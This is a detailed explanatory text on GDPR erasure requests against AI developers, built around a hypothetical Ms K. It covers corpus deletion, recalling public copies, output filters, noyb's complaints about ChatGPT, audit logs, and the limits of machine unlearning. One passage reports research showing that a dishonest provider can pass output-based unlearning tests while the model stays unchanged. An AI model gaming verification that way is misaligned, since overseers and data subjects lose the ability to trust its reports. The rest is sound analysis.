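If Ms K. asks a developer to erase her data after it has trained a model on the 2011 forum page, deleting the page from the corpus will not change the model. In its draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB lists the difficulty of deleting data from a trained model as one of the main consequences of scraping for the people concerned. The developer may therefore have to give Ms K. separate answers about the corpus, copies that other people have made, and the model.

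### When a developer has to erase

The GDPR's official text, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives six grounds for erasure in Article 17(1). A controller must erase someone's data without undue delay if:

- it no longer needs the data for its purpose;
- the person withdraws her consent and there is no other legal ground;
- the person objects and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds;
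- it processed the data unlawfully;
- EU or national law obliges it to erase them;
- it collected the data when offering an online service to a child.

Ms K. never consented, so she would mainly rely on unlawful processing or on an objection. If a former friend posted the remark about her health, probably no exception allows the developer to keep health data. Under the EDPB's draft, a plausible request is enough, so Ms K. should not have to prove her illness.

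If she posted the remark herself, the developer can argue that she made it public, so she would do better to object under Article 21. She must give reasons relating to her own situation, such as that she is looking for work and employers might find the remark. According to the Data Protection Commission's *The right to object to processing of personal data*, the developer must then stop processing the data unless it has compelling legitimate reasons to continue or needs the data for certain legal claims. It will struggle to find a compelling reason for keeping one forum page in a corpus of billions. It has a better argument for leaving the model unchanged, because removing her data from it could be very expensive.

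While the developer considers her objection, Ms K. can demand a restriction under Article 18. The developer may then store the page but not train on it, which helps her if a training run is about to start.

Under Article 17(3), a controller may refuse erasure to the extent that it needs the data for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, research and archiving, or legal claims. The research exception applies only if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it, which losing one page will hardly ever do. A developer in a lawsuit over its training data may have to keep the disputed material as evidence, but this does not entitle it to train another model on that material.

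The developer has one to three months to respond, as for an access request. The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) recommends that the developer tell people whether it has understood their request as concerning the training data or the model. Otherwise Ms K. could receive a letter confirming deletion from the training data and wrongly assume that the chatbot can no longer repeat the remark.

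### Deleting the page from the crawl and the corpus

A developer usually has at least two copies of the page, one in the raw crawl and one in the cleaned corpus. The raw copy is easiest to find by the page's address. In 2024 the CNIL advised scrapers to keep page addresses, but it now says that the GDPR does not require this for every page. It still presents an index of addresses, like Common Crawl's, as one way to find people's data in a very large corpus. Without an index, the developer can search for details that Ms K. supplies, as it would for an access request.

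Crawlers pack many pages into each archive file, so the developer has to write a new file without the requester's forum page and delete the old file and any backups. This is routine work, and one month should normally be enough. The developer should then search the cleaned corpus by wording as well as by address. Software that removes duplicates keeps only one copy of a text that appears on several sites, so if the developer deletes only the original page and later rebuilds the corpus from the raw crawl, the software may keep a copy from another site instead.

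Deleted data can also return when an outside source supplies it again. A Belgian telephone subscriber asked Proximus, which publishes telephone directories, to leave out his details, and it did. His telephone company then sent Proximus an update that did not mark the details as confidential, and Proximus's software listed him again. The Belgian authority fined Proximus 20,000 euros. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-129/21* (2022) explains that Proximus had to inform the telephone company that had supplied the details of his request, as well as the directories that had received them from Proximus.

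The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch expects the Court to decide similarly about other chains of companies that pass on data. If so, a developer that got Ms K.'s page from someone else's dataset should tell whoever compiled the dataset about her request, or the page will return with the next version. The Court also allowed the subscriber to contact any one of the companies, because they all relied on the same consent. Ms K. gave no consent, so that part of the ruling does not help her.

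The developer can keep the page out of future crawls by adding it to an opt-out list of the kind the EDPB suggests. Listing the page's address might be enough, although that would not block copies at other addresses. The list itself contains some personal data, so the developer should use it only to block collection.

As proof, Ms K. can expect a dated confirmation listing which versions of the corpus the developer searched and what it removed. She can't check the confirmation herself unless the corpus is public.

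### Recalling public copies

If the developer has published its corpus, other people may have downloaded the page, and two provisions require the developer to contact them. Under Article 19, it must tell each recipient about the erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If Ms K. asks, it must also tell her who the recipients are. Under Article 17(2), which covers data the developer made public, it must take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to inform other controllers that she wants them to erase links to the data and copies of them. In the Proximus case, the Court included search engine operators among those a controller has to inform.

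A developer can do this only if it prepared before publication. The CNIL recommends logging downloads or, especially for riskier data, giving access through a programming interface (API), which lets the developer control what users can still retrieve. The developer can also number its dataset versions and use the licence to require anyone who reuses the dataset to carry out later erasures. If it offered an anonymous download, it can do little more than put a notice on the download page.

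The notice should identify the page by its record number, which is enough for someone who has the dataset. Naming Ms K. and saying that her page contains sensitive information would lead curious readers to it. Messaging known recipients directly is safer than publishing a notice.

The developer can send the messages within days, but it cannot expect all the copies to be gone by any particular date. It can prove that it sent the messages and record any replies. Even a recipient who confirms deletion may have trained a model on the page.

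### What can be done about the weights

The developer first has to find out whether the model has retained anything about Ms K., which it cannot tell from the corpus alone. It may try to refuse her request under Article 11 by arguing that it cannot identify her in the model. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that reading this rule broadly would create a loophole, since developers can almost always say this about a language model. The CNIL accepts the argument in many cases, but says that a developer can ask people for the prompts that revealed their data. Ms K. could send the developer the prompts that made the chatbot mention her illness.

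If a model has retained a person's data, the most reliable remedy is to retrain it from scratch on the corrected corpus. Lawyers disagree about whether the person can demand retraining. Grasshoff and colleagues report that Juliussen, Rui and Johansen argue that the person can, because full retraining is the only method with a proven guarantee. The CNIL considers cost and the freedom to conduct a business relevant, so a developer may refuse if retraining would be disproportionate.

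The CNIL gives two examples. In the first, a public figure asks a developer to erase him from a large language model that properly informs people about the functions of public figures. The developer can in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. In the second, a company has trained a model on real insurance cases, and a man discovers that it discloses the financial settlement of his claim. The company must in principle propose a solution.

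Ms K.'s case is closer to that of the man with the insurance claim. She is not a public figure, and disclosing her illness could harm her, so a flat refusal would be hard to defend. But the developer may not have to spend millions on retraining for her alone, since the CNIL allows developers to retrain periodically and deal with many requests together. If a developer trains a new model once a year, someone who requests erasure just after training has begun may wait about a year, while the GDPR allows three months at most. The CNIL accepts an output filter in the meantime.

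A new model also helps only if the developer trains it from scratch, which the developers of Apertus did not do for version 1.5.

Machine unlearning, which changes the trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been in its corpus, could be much cheaper. Grasshoff and colleagues consider it the best feasible approach today but list several drawbacks. Many methods leave traces of the data, and there is no standard way to check the result. The model may get worse, sometimes sharply, as the developer removes more data, and the damage may affect some groups of people more than others. Unlearning can also expose the person who asked for it, since an attacker who can query the model before and after may use the differences to reconstruct the removed data. Developers can also use unlearning to correct a fact, by removing the false version and then training the model on the true one.

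A developer that runs a model only on its own computers has one set of weights to replace. If it has supplied the weights to known customers, Article 19 requires it to inform them of the erasure, and the CNIL expects it to provide an updated version, if necessary with a contract that requires customers to use it. After a public release, informing everyone who has the model is nearly impossible. Grasshoff and colleagues point out that people have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times. They suggest building an update mechanism into published models, as software makers do, but the files are many gigabytes and nobody can force users to install them.

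Even users who install the update may have built other models from the old weights. Grasshoff and colleagues call these "models in the dark", because the developer and the people concerned often don't know that they exist. Each participant in a chain of derived models usually knows only its direct suppliers and customers. Ms K. may complain to a company whose chatbot uses the fourth model in such a chain. If the company removes her data from that model, the three earlier models and any others built from them can still contain it.

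### Filtering the chatbot's answers

An output filter is the quickest way to stop a chatbot from disclosing Ms K.'s illness. The company that runs the chatbot can often add a rule within days and test it with the prompts she reported. These tests are the only proof that the filter works, and they cover only the prompts that someone tried. A company that only licenses the model needs its provider to give it the means to install the filter.

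The CNIL prefers general rules to a list of people who have complained. Under a general rule, software looks for personal data in every answer and replaces them with neutral terms, unless the system is meant to provide such data. This also protects people who have never heard of the model. A list of names can attract attention to the people on it. If a chatbot answers questions about other little-known people but not about Ms K., users may infer that she asked for her data to be removed.

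A filter can remove much of the harm to Ms K., whose main concern is that strangers might learn about her illness, if it reliably prevents this and nobody can get hold of the weights and run the model without it. The law firm blog Privacy World objects that a filter only hides the data and does not reduce the interference with people's rights. The blog is right that filtering is not erasure, but it underestimates this benefit.

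The company also has to check where the answer came from. If the chatbot found the forum page through a live web search, neither retraining nor unlearning would stop it from finding the page again. Ms K. would have to ask the forum's operator to take the page down, and the chatbot's operator to block it as a source.

### Comparing the five responses

| Response | Effect | Likely time | What remains |
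|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion before the next training run | Keeps the page out of later models trained from scratch | Up to a month for the corpus, longer until a new model is ready | The current weights and other people's copies |
| Output filter | Blocks some or all answers about her | Days or weeks | Everything in the weights |
| Machine unlearning | Reduces or removes the page's influence on the weights | Less than retraining | Possible traces, and older copies of the model |
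| Retraining from scratch | Produces weights that never learned from the page | Weeks or months for a large model | Older copies of the model and models derived from them |
| Refusal | None | A reply within a month | All data, and written reasons that she can challenge |

A developer can combine these options. For Ms K., it could delete the page from the corpus straight away, filter the model's answers, and leave the page out of the next model it trains from scratch. It could refuse to retrain the current model early and explain why. The CNIL warns that once better techniques exist, developers will have to grant some requests they can refuse today. The developer would therefore be wise to record which requests it refused for technical reasons, so that it can reopen them.

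### noyb's complaints about false statements

Erasure is even harder when a chatbot invents information about someone, because there may be no source page to delete. noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI over such inventions.

The first is the Austrian complaint of April 2024 about a wrong date of birth. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date and argued that correction was impossible. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him.

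If the only choice is to block all answers about a person or none, the consequences depend on who the person is. Blocking all answers about a well-known campaigner deprives the public of information it has good reason to seek. The public would lose very little if all answers about Ms K. were blocked, although the block could also affect other women with the same name.

The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private person from Trondheim, Norway, who asked ChatGPT who he was. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT described him as a man who had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened. In its complaint to the Norwegian authority, noyb (2025) relied on Article 5(1)(d) GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate. According to its case log, noyb wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory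 output and fine-tune the model to stop it producing inaccurate results.

OpenAI could easily delete a stored answer. Fine-tuning could make this story less likely, but nobody can guarantee that the model will not invent a different one. Removing pages from the corpus would not help, since no page contained the story.

A prior question is whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data at all. Jansen and Per Meyerdierks argue in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026) that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. Even on this view, Holmen has a strong case, because the answer about him gave his full name, included details that resembled his real life, and read like a factual report.

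The Irish authority now leads both cases, and neither complaint has led to a known decision. The last step noyb's log records for the first is the authority passing it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. A later copy of the log lists the second as still pending about twenty months after noyb filed it. The central question of whether a developer may answer a correction request with a filter therefore remains open.

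### Keeping an audit record after erasure

Erasure also makes it harder to check what a model learned from. An auditor needs the corpus exactly as it was during training. The developer can deposit a hash of the corpus with the auditor to show that nobody has changed it, since changing even one letter would change the hash. Once the developer deletes Ms K.'s page, the hash of the corpus no longer matches the deposited one. The auditor then can't distinguish a lawful erasure from an attempt to hide pirated books.

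Some systems do not allow deletion. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory in AI agents, discusses append-only ledgers, which allow new entries but no changes to old ones. It concludes that complying with an erasure request would break the append-only rule.

The developer can avoid most of this conflict by storing the hashes separately from the pages. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes an append-only log in which each entry contains a hash of its content and can include the hash of the previous entry. These links form a chain that breaks if anyone secretly changes or removes an entry. *Federated Sovereign Transport Protocol (FSTP)* (2026) describes a system that deletes the content but leaves its hash, so the chain stays intact. Similarly, in the unlearning method of *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), the training log may keep a record's number to mark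 its place in the training order after the text is deleted.

The FSTP paper leaves open whether keeping the hash complies with Article 17, and for Ms K. the answer depends on what others could do with it. As with the hashes planned for the Apertus filter, someone who already has the text can compute its hash, find it in the list, and learn that the page was in the corpus and that the developer removed it. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each page before computing the hash, and deleting the number together with the page. Without the number, nobody can use the hash to test guesses, but nobody, including the auditor, can prove what the deleted page said either.

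The developer could then keep a versioned removal log. Before training, it records a hash for every page and deposits a hash of the whole list with an independent party. When it grants a request, it deletes the page and adds an entry to the log with the record number, the date, the legal ground and the affected versions of the corpus, but no name. It signs the entry and gives the corpus a new version number. An auditor can later confirm that all the other pages are unchanged and count the removed pages. If the developer has removed 10,000 pages from a corpus of a billion, the auditor can still check 99.999 per cent of it.

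If a corpus is public, anyone who has kept version 1 can compare it with version 2 and see exactly which pages people wanted to hide. The developer can make this harder by releasing new versions rarely and removing other pages, such as low-quality ones, at the same time. It can also publish only the number of erasures and keep the detailed log for authorities and auditors.

The log does not prove that the developer removed the right pages. A developer could delete embarrassing material and record it as a series of privacy requests. An independent person could prevent this by checking a random sample of pages before deletion, but would have to read some people's data to do so. A developer could also keep a sealed copy of the original corpus for auditors, but it would need an exception under Article 17(3) for every page that it should have erased. The AI Act's duty to document training data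 is a weak basis for keeping the copy, since a developer can document its sources without keeping every page. Ms K. might prefer a sealed copy if she wanted to sue the developer. Under Article 18, she can ask it to restrict the use of unlawfully processed data instead of erasing them, which would preserve her evidence.

There is little practical experience with such arrangements. *Privacy Engineering* (2026), a review of the research, found several systems that delete content and keep a signed confirmation as proof. Few studies had tested these systems with many requests and participants, or documented what happens when a duty to preserve data overrides an erasure request.

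## Testing a claim that a model has unlearned someone's data

Suppose a developer answers Ms K.'s erasure request by writing that it has deleted her forum page and that its model has "unlearned" it. She can't check either statement. The second is also ambiguous, because researchers use "unlearning" for anything from training a new model to teaching the old one to avoid a subject.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

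Unlearning is exact if it yields the same distribution of models as training without the data. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran et al., 2019) defines it through distributions because training is partly random. Two runs on the same corpus produce different models, and runs on different corpora can in principle produce the same model. Inspecting a model's weights therefore cannot prove exact unlearning. The proof has to come from the unlearning procedure, which must guarantee the result if the developer follows it correctly.

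The approximate version tolerates a small difference. Let F be the forget set (Ms K.'s page and any copies), and R the retain set, meaning the rest of the corpus. Let U be the model after unlearning and T a model made from R alone. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use a definition that requires, for every set S of possible models:

P(U in S) ≤ e^ε × P(T in S) + δ

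P(T in S) ≤ e^ε × P(U in S) + δ

P stands for probability and e is the constant 2.718. S can be any group of models that a test could pick out, such as all those that name Ms K.'s illness when asked about her. ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, which *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) explains as the probability that the strict limit fails. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact.

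Suppose δ is zero and 1 per cent of models that never saw the page would name her illness by coincidence. At most 1.1 per cent of unlearned models may then name it if ε = 0.1, and at most 2.7 per cent if ε = 1. If ε = 5, the limit is 148 per cent, which rules out nothing. Ms K. therefore learns almost nothing from a developer that advertises "certified" unlearning without giving ε.

Most proofs behind such certificates also assume a convex loss. The loss is the number that training is meant to minimize, and it is convex if its graph is shaped like a single bowl. The loss of a large neural network is not convex, because its graph has many dips and ridges. Sarmasarkar and colleagues count only a handful of recent methods with proofs that do not assume convexity.

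### What it costs to train again

Retraining from scratch on R satisfies the exact definition. At six operations per parameter and token (two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights), a model the size of the larger first Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, needs:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 500 years to retrain the model, and 4,000 of them would need about a month and a half. At an assumed rent of two dollars per processor-hour, retraining would cost almost nine million dollars, not counting staff, failed runs or the later tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. If Ms K.'s page has 500 tokens, training on it once took one such processor about half a second. The developer would therefore spend practically all the money repeating the training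 on other data.

If the developer retrains once for 10,000 requests, the cost is about 900 dollars each.

### Training in separate shards

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which reduces the computation needed for later retraining. The developer divides the corpus into shards and trains a separate model on each, without any exchange between the models. The system answers a question by combining the models' predictions, for instance by majority vote. If someone asks for erasure, the developer deletes the page from its shard and retrains only that shard's model. With 20 shards, this takes about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining.

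The developer can reduce the retraining work a little more by dividing each shard into slices. The software adds the slices one at a time and saves a copy of the model before each addition, so retraining can start from the last copy made before the deleted page was added. On average, slicing reduces the work for a single request by at most a third.

Sharding saves less time as deletion requests accumulate. If k requests fall at random on n shards, a given shard is unaffected with probability (1 − 1/n)^k. With 20 shards and 50 requests, that is (19/20)⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, so a developer that handles the requests together can expect to retrain 18 or 19 of its 20 models. In experiments, Bourtoule and colleagues found that the time saved disappeared once there were more than about three requests per shard.

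Duplicates cause the same problem on a smaller scale. The method works best if each person's data sit in one shard. If five copies of Ms K.'s page from different sites are assigned to shards at random, her request alone affects four or five shards on average. To avoid this, the developer would have to find the copies before training and put them in the same shard.

More shards would help with erasure, but each model would learn from less text. On simple data about shopping habits, SISA with 20 shards made retraining 4.6 times as fast for eight requests and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, retraining was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by more than 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on public data reduced the loss of accuracy considerably, but if that model had learned from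 personal data, it would need an unlearning method of its own.

Bourtoule and colleagues also suggest putting the data of people who are likely to request erasure into a few small shards. They warn that this could make the model less fair, since some groups may have more reason to request it. For a web corpus, the developer would have to sort people by how sensitive their pages are, which means searching for the remarks about health that it should be trying to avoid.

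SISA is of little use for the language models that people complain about today. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer cannot add it to a model already trained in the ordinary way. A developer that adopted it from the start would have to run 20 models for every answer, each trained on only a twentieth of the corpus.

### Changing the weights of a finished model

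Most unlearning methods for language models train the finished model a little further with a different loss. Ordinary training uses the loss −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the text y after the text x. This loss is small when the model predicts the text well.

Gradient ascent, the simplest method, reverses the sign for the forget set:

Loss = average over F of log p(y|x)

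The software can now reduce the loss only by making Ms K.'s text less probable. Because log p(y|x) has no lower limit, the loss can always fall further. If the software continues for too long, the model loses its general ability to produce language, which *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) calls "catastrophic collapse". Some variants therefore add ordinary training on R to preserve the model's other abilities.

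Negative preference optimisation (NPO) comes from a technique for training chatbots on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. It keeps only the rejected half and treats the forget set as rejected answers. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) gives its loss as:

Loss = average over F of (2/β) × log(1 + (p(y|x) / p₀(y|x))^β)

Here p₀ is the probability before unlearning, and β (beta) controls how soon the push weakens. This loss cannot fall below zero. At the start, p equals p₀ and NPO pushes the probability down exactly as hard as gradient ascent does. If q is the ratio of p to p₀, the strength of the push is 2q^β / (1 + q^β) times that of gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, the push is 18 per cent as strong as gradient ascent's once the text is ten billion times less likely than before. A passage of 50 tokens becomes that unlikely if the probability of each token falls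 by only 37 per cent. The weaker push protects the model, but *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) warns that it can also leave unwanted knowledge in place.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal calculations. Between reading a token and predicting the next one, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. RMU pushes the activations for the forget set towards a random target and holds the others where they were:

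Loss = average over F of ‖h(x) − c·v‖² + α × average over R of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

In this formula, h(x) is the model's activations for the text x, and h₀(x) is the original model's activations for the same text. The random direction is v, c sets how far along it the target lies, α (alpha) is the weight given to preserving everything else, and ‖…‖² is a squared distance. After successful training, the model processes Ms K.'s page as if it were noise. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* criticises RMU for giving no guidance on what the model should answer instead. If a chatbot wrote sensibly about everyone else but produced gibberish about Ms K., an attentive user would infer that somebody had removed information about her.

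None of these three formulas contains T, the model that was never trained on the page. A low loss therefore shows that the method has met its own target, but a separate test is needed to determine whether the result resembles a model trained without her data.

### What the benchmarks test

Researchers have mostly tested unlearning on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of material to forget and questions to ask the model afterwards. Papers had been using different tests, which made their results hard to compare, so *OpenUnlearning* (2025) brought several benchmarks together and compared eight methods on ten measures.

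TOFU consists of facts about fictional authors. MUSE uses news articles and books, and checks whether the model still repeats them word for word, answers questions about them, or reveals that they were in its training data. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking. TOFU comes closest to Ms K.'s case because it concerns facts about individuals, but researchers train a finished model on these facts shortly before removing them. As *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) acknowledges, a model may represent real personal information from its original training differently from facts added later. A method that works on TOFU may therefore fail on a forum page that was one of billions of pages in the original training data.

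*RA²* (2026) reports a favourable result for a new unlearning method, applied to four portions of dangerous biology in turn. The model answered 54.6 per cent of the WMDP biology questions correctly after the first portion and 27.4 per cent after the fourth. Guessing among four options would give 25 per cent. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, declined gradually but stayed above 53 per cent.

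This is encouraging for a developer with a few subjects to remove, but erasure requests keep arriving. A small loss of ability with each round would add up over the years until retraining became the better choice. The score near 25 per cent also shows only that the model no longer picks the right option. It might still give the answer in its own words or when asked differently.

Some unlearning methods do more damage than others to knowledge they should preserve. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) classifies NPO as "collateral-dominant". In Ms K.'s case, the damage would most likely be to knowledge about the other women with her name, or about other people in the same forum thread.

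### How forgotten content comes back

Operators often compress a model before using it to save memory. They store each weight with 4 bits instead of 16, rounding it to one of 16 possible values. *QUAIL* (2026) explains why this can undo unlearning. Suppose the weights lie between −0.8 and 0.8, so each of the 16 values covers a range 0.1 wide. If unlearning changed a weight from 0.23 to 0.26, both numbers fall in the same range, and compression rounds them to the same value. Unlearning methods are designed to change the weights as little as possible to protect the model's other abilities, so many of their changes are small enough for compression to erase.

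*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using TOFU, MUSE news articles and a set of biographies. Compression to 4 bits systematically restored forgotten content in models that had passed the same tests at 16 bits. None of the seven methods made the model forget thoroughly, kept it useful and withstood compression all at once. When Khan and Sohel adjusted the settings until the forgetting survived compression, the model's accuracy collapsed on the material it was supposed to keep.

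Newer methods do better, though not on everything. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports these scores for forgotten material in MUSE, where lower is better:

| Test | Before compression | After compression to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| News, word-for-word repetition | 1.10 | 5.79 |
| News, knowledge of the content | 19.37 | 28.80 |
| Books, word-for-word repetition | 0.90 | 0.87 |
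| Books, knowledge of the content | 30.90 | 25.48 |

The paper describes memorisation as still low after compression, which is fair for the books, but the model's knowledge of the news articles rose by almost half. Results for *RA²* barely changed after compression to 8 and 4 bits, but the tests covered dangerous knowledge, not personal data. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) found that forgetting is fragile when it depends on very precise weight settings, and made it considerably more robust on MUSE by choosing settings that need less precision. A developer can therefore reduce the problem by planning for compression, but can hardly do so for an open model that other people compress themselves.

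Further training can also bring content back, even when it doesn't include the forgotten material. Bogen and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers removed a model's knowledge of biological hazards, then recovered it by training the model on harmless, unrelated text. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could restore Ms K.'s remark in the same way, without knowing that the model had ever contained it. Some researchers now test for this routinely. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), for instance, retrains models after unlearning to see how much they relearn, and proposes a correction that makes relearning harder.

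Sometimes a user can recover supposedly unlearned data by asking in another language. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* asked a model about forgotten facts in other languages and found that an unlearning method could pass in one language and fail in another. The study covers one method and invented facts, so it does not show how common this is, but it gives European developers a good reason to test in other languages as well as English.

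These experiments do not establish a general rate at which unlearned data reappear, because they use different models, material and scoring, and most test for large bodies of text or subjects that many documents cover. Measuring the rate for single remarks about private people would require an experiment designed for that purpose.

### An audit that can disprove a guarantee

Sarmasarkar and colleagues developed a direct test of ε. The auditor divides the possible forget data into batches and picks about half of them at random. It trains a model on these and the retain set, applies the unlearning method to remove the chosen batches, and then uses the resulting model to guess which batches were chosen. If the unlearning worked perfectly, about half the guesses would be right. If more are right, the auditor can use the success rate to calculate a minimum value for ε at 95 per cent confidence.

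In their test on a small image classifier, with the images to forget chosen at random, ε was at least 79.5 for gradient ascent and 81.5 for further training on the retained images. Either value makes the guarantee worthless. A method that adjusts the weights using the curvature of the loss did worst, with ε at least 142.5. Its mathematical proof holds only for convex losses, and this classifier's loss is not convex, so a developer could have quoted the proof to Ms K. in good faith and still been wrong.

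A low score does not confirm that a model has unlearned the data, although a high score can refute the claim. Gradient ascent, which failed clearly on images, scored a minimum of only 0.17 on a small model trained on Shakespeare's characters. A certified method that limits the size of the weights and adds random noise scored about zero, as it should have. But it also scored about zero when the researchers set its permitted ε to 100,000, which made the guarantee meaningless. Either the method removes the data much more thoroughly than its proof requires, or the audit misses traces that remain.

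The audit also takes far too much compute for a large model. For the uncertified methods, the auditor trained and unlearned 50 models to calibrate the guesses and ten more to make them. For a model that takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, this would require as much compute as retraining it 60 times. A developer can realistically use such an audit to choose a method on small models, but has to test its own large model in some other way.

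### Removal, suppression and the aim of the law

Bogen and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, argue that "unlearning" covers two different goals: removal, which eliminates the influence of training data on the weights, and suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely. Most methods for generative models aim at suppression, and the group thinks these methods have more in common with ordinary training for good behaviour than with forgetting.

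Removing data does not guarantee that a model stops producing them. If a developer deletes a telephone number and retrains, the new model can still generate that number by chance because it has learned the format of telephone numbers. The problem is more serious with health data. If a user tells a chatbot Ms K.'s age, her town and some details of her life, the model might infer her illness from what it learned about similar people, even if the corpus never contained a page about her. Suppression has the opposite weakness, since the data may remain in the weights and come out under unusual questioning.

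What Ms K. needs therefore depends on what she objects to.

| Her objection | What would meet it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| The developer had no right to train on her page | A model trained without it | A filter, or training the model to avoid the subject |
| Strangers can learn about her illness from the chatbot | Reliable suppression | Retraining, if the model can still infer the illness or find the page online |
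| Anyone can extract the remark from published weights | New weights without the remark, for users who install them | A filter that users can switch off |

The group makes the point in the first row about people who never consented to the use of their data. The second row resembles removing links from a search engine while the page itself stays online.

Deciding what to remove is also difficult. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's pictures should include family photographs, or those with the person in the background. In a forum thread, other users may quote Ms K.'s remark in their replies or write "get well soon" under her name. If the developer removes only her own post, the model can still learn about the illness from the replies. Removing the whole thread would also delete what other people wrote about themselves.

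The group doubts that unlearning will ever deliver full legal compliance and advises regulators to expect reasonable best efforts instead. Given the test results, nobody could honestly promise more. But a regulator can judge those efforts only if the developer documents them, and a letter saying only that the data was "unlearned" doesn't describe what the developer did.

### What a credible claim has to show

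A developer that has retrained its model should show which version of the corpus it used, that the page and its copies were missing from that version, and that training started from random weights and not from the old model. Tests of the new model's answers add little to this evidence. If the chatbot still names Ms K.'s illness, the answer may be a guess, but the developer should check for copies it overlooked before concluding this.

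A developer that has changed the weights of an existing model needs more evidence. It should name the method and, if it claims a guarantee, give ε and δ and explain why the conditions of the proof hold for its model. It will seldom be able to support such a guarantee for a large language model, so its claim will depend on tests.

Tests should cover every version of the model that people use, including compressed and adapted ones, with the output filter switched off. Otherwise an unchanged model may pass because the filter blocks answers that would reveal the data. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) showed with image classifiers that a dishonest provider can satisfy tests based only on a model's answers while leaving the model the same inside.

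The questions about the remark should vary, for example in their language, their wording and their use of hints that a former friend of Ms K. would know. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* recommends that every claim state which of these variations the tests covered. The number of attempts also matters, because a chatbot's answers vary. If the illness does not come up in 300 independent attempts, the true disclosure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To lower this limit to 0.1 per cent, the developer needs about 3,000 attempts without a disclosure.

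The results would ideally be compared with those from a model trained without the page, but the developer wanted to avoid paying for that training. Instead, the developer can replace Ms K.'s illness in the forum sentence with each of a hundred others that are about as common, and compare the probability the model assigns to each version, including the original. If the true sentence ranks first, the model has probably retained something. If it ranks near the middle, this test has found no trace. The developer should run the same comparison on the model before unlearning, because finding no trace afterwards is not evidence that the method works if the model never retained the sentence.

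Finally, the developer should report what else the unlearning changed. It can prompt the model about other people with the same name and about the forum's general subject, and repeat a broad test of ability. If the model produces nothing about Ms K. because it can no longer produce sensible output about anyone, it has not unlearned her page in any useful sense.

### Keeping the erased text in order to test

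Almost all of these tests require the remark that Ms K. wanted the developer to erase. A tester has to know her illness to recognise it in an answer, and needs the wording of the remark to measure its probability. Zhou and colleagues' proposed method for catching dishonest providers compares how the old and new models process the erased data, so someone must keep both the data and the old model. Sarmasarkar and colleagues' audit involves repeatedly training models on the data to be erased. Bogen and colleagues note that even a filter may need to store the information it blocks.

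A hash of the page cannot replace the text, because a tester cannot use a hash to write questions, recognise a paraphrase or measure the probability the model assigns to the text.

The developer could finish testing before deleting the text. This keeps the delay short, but the developer would then have no way to test the compressed version released the following month. Grasshoff and colleagues describe a related problem with models that learn continuously. Each version builds on the last, so a single request affects all later versions, and the developer would have to repeat the tests for each.

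Grasshoff and colleagues warn that any attack on a model to find out what it has stored can reveal someone else's data. Given Article 11 GDPR, they also think it is debatable whether a controller must run such tests. A tester can limit the harm to others by asking only about Ms K. and deleting unrelated answers immediately.

In her case, the simplest solution is to ask her, since she has already written to the developer and has only one sentence to decide about. She could explicitly agree to let an independent tester keep the sentence, separately from any training data, for as long as the developer offers models descended from the one that was trained on her page. Or she could keep it herself and supply it for each test, which gives her more control but also more work. If she refuses both, the developer has to delete the text and can vouch only for the versions it has already tested.

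## Obtaining training data as a public authority

Ms K. can ask a developer what it holds about her and what it has deleted, but she can't check the answer. Several public authorities can demand evidence, which they must keep confidential. They differ mainly in whether they can inspect the corpus itself or only documents about it.

| Authority | Provision | When it can act | What it can obtain | Duty of secrecy |
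|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | Article 58 GDPR | Whenever its tasks require it, with or without a complaint | All personal data and information it needs, and access to premises and equipment | Article 54(2) GDPR |
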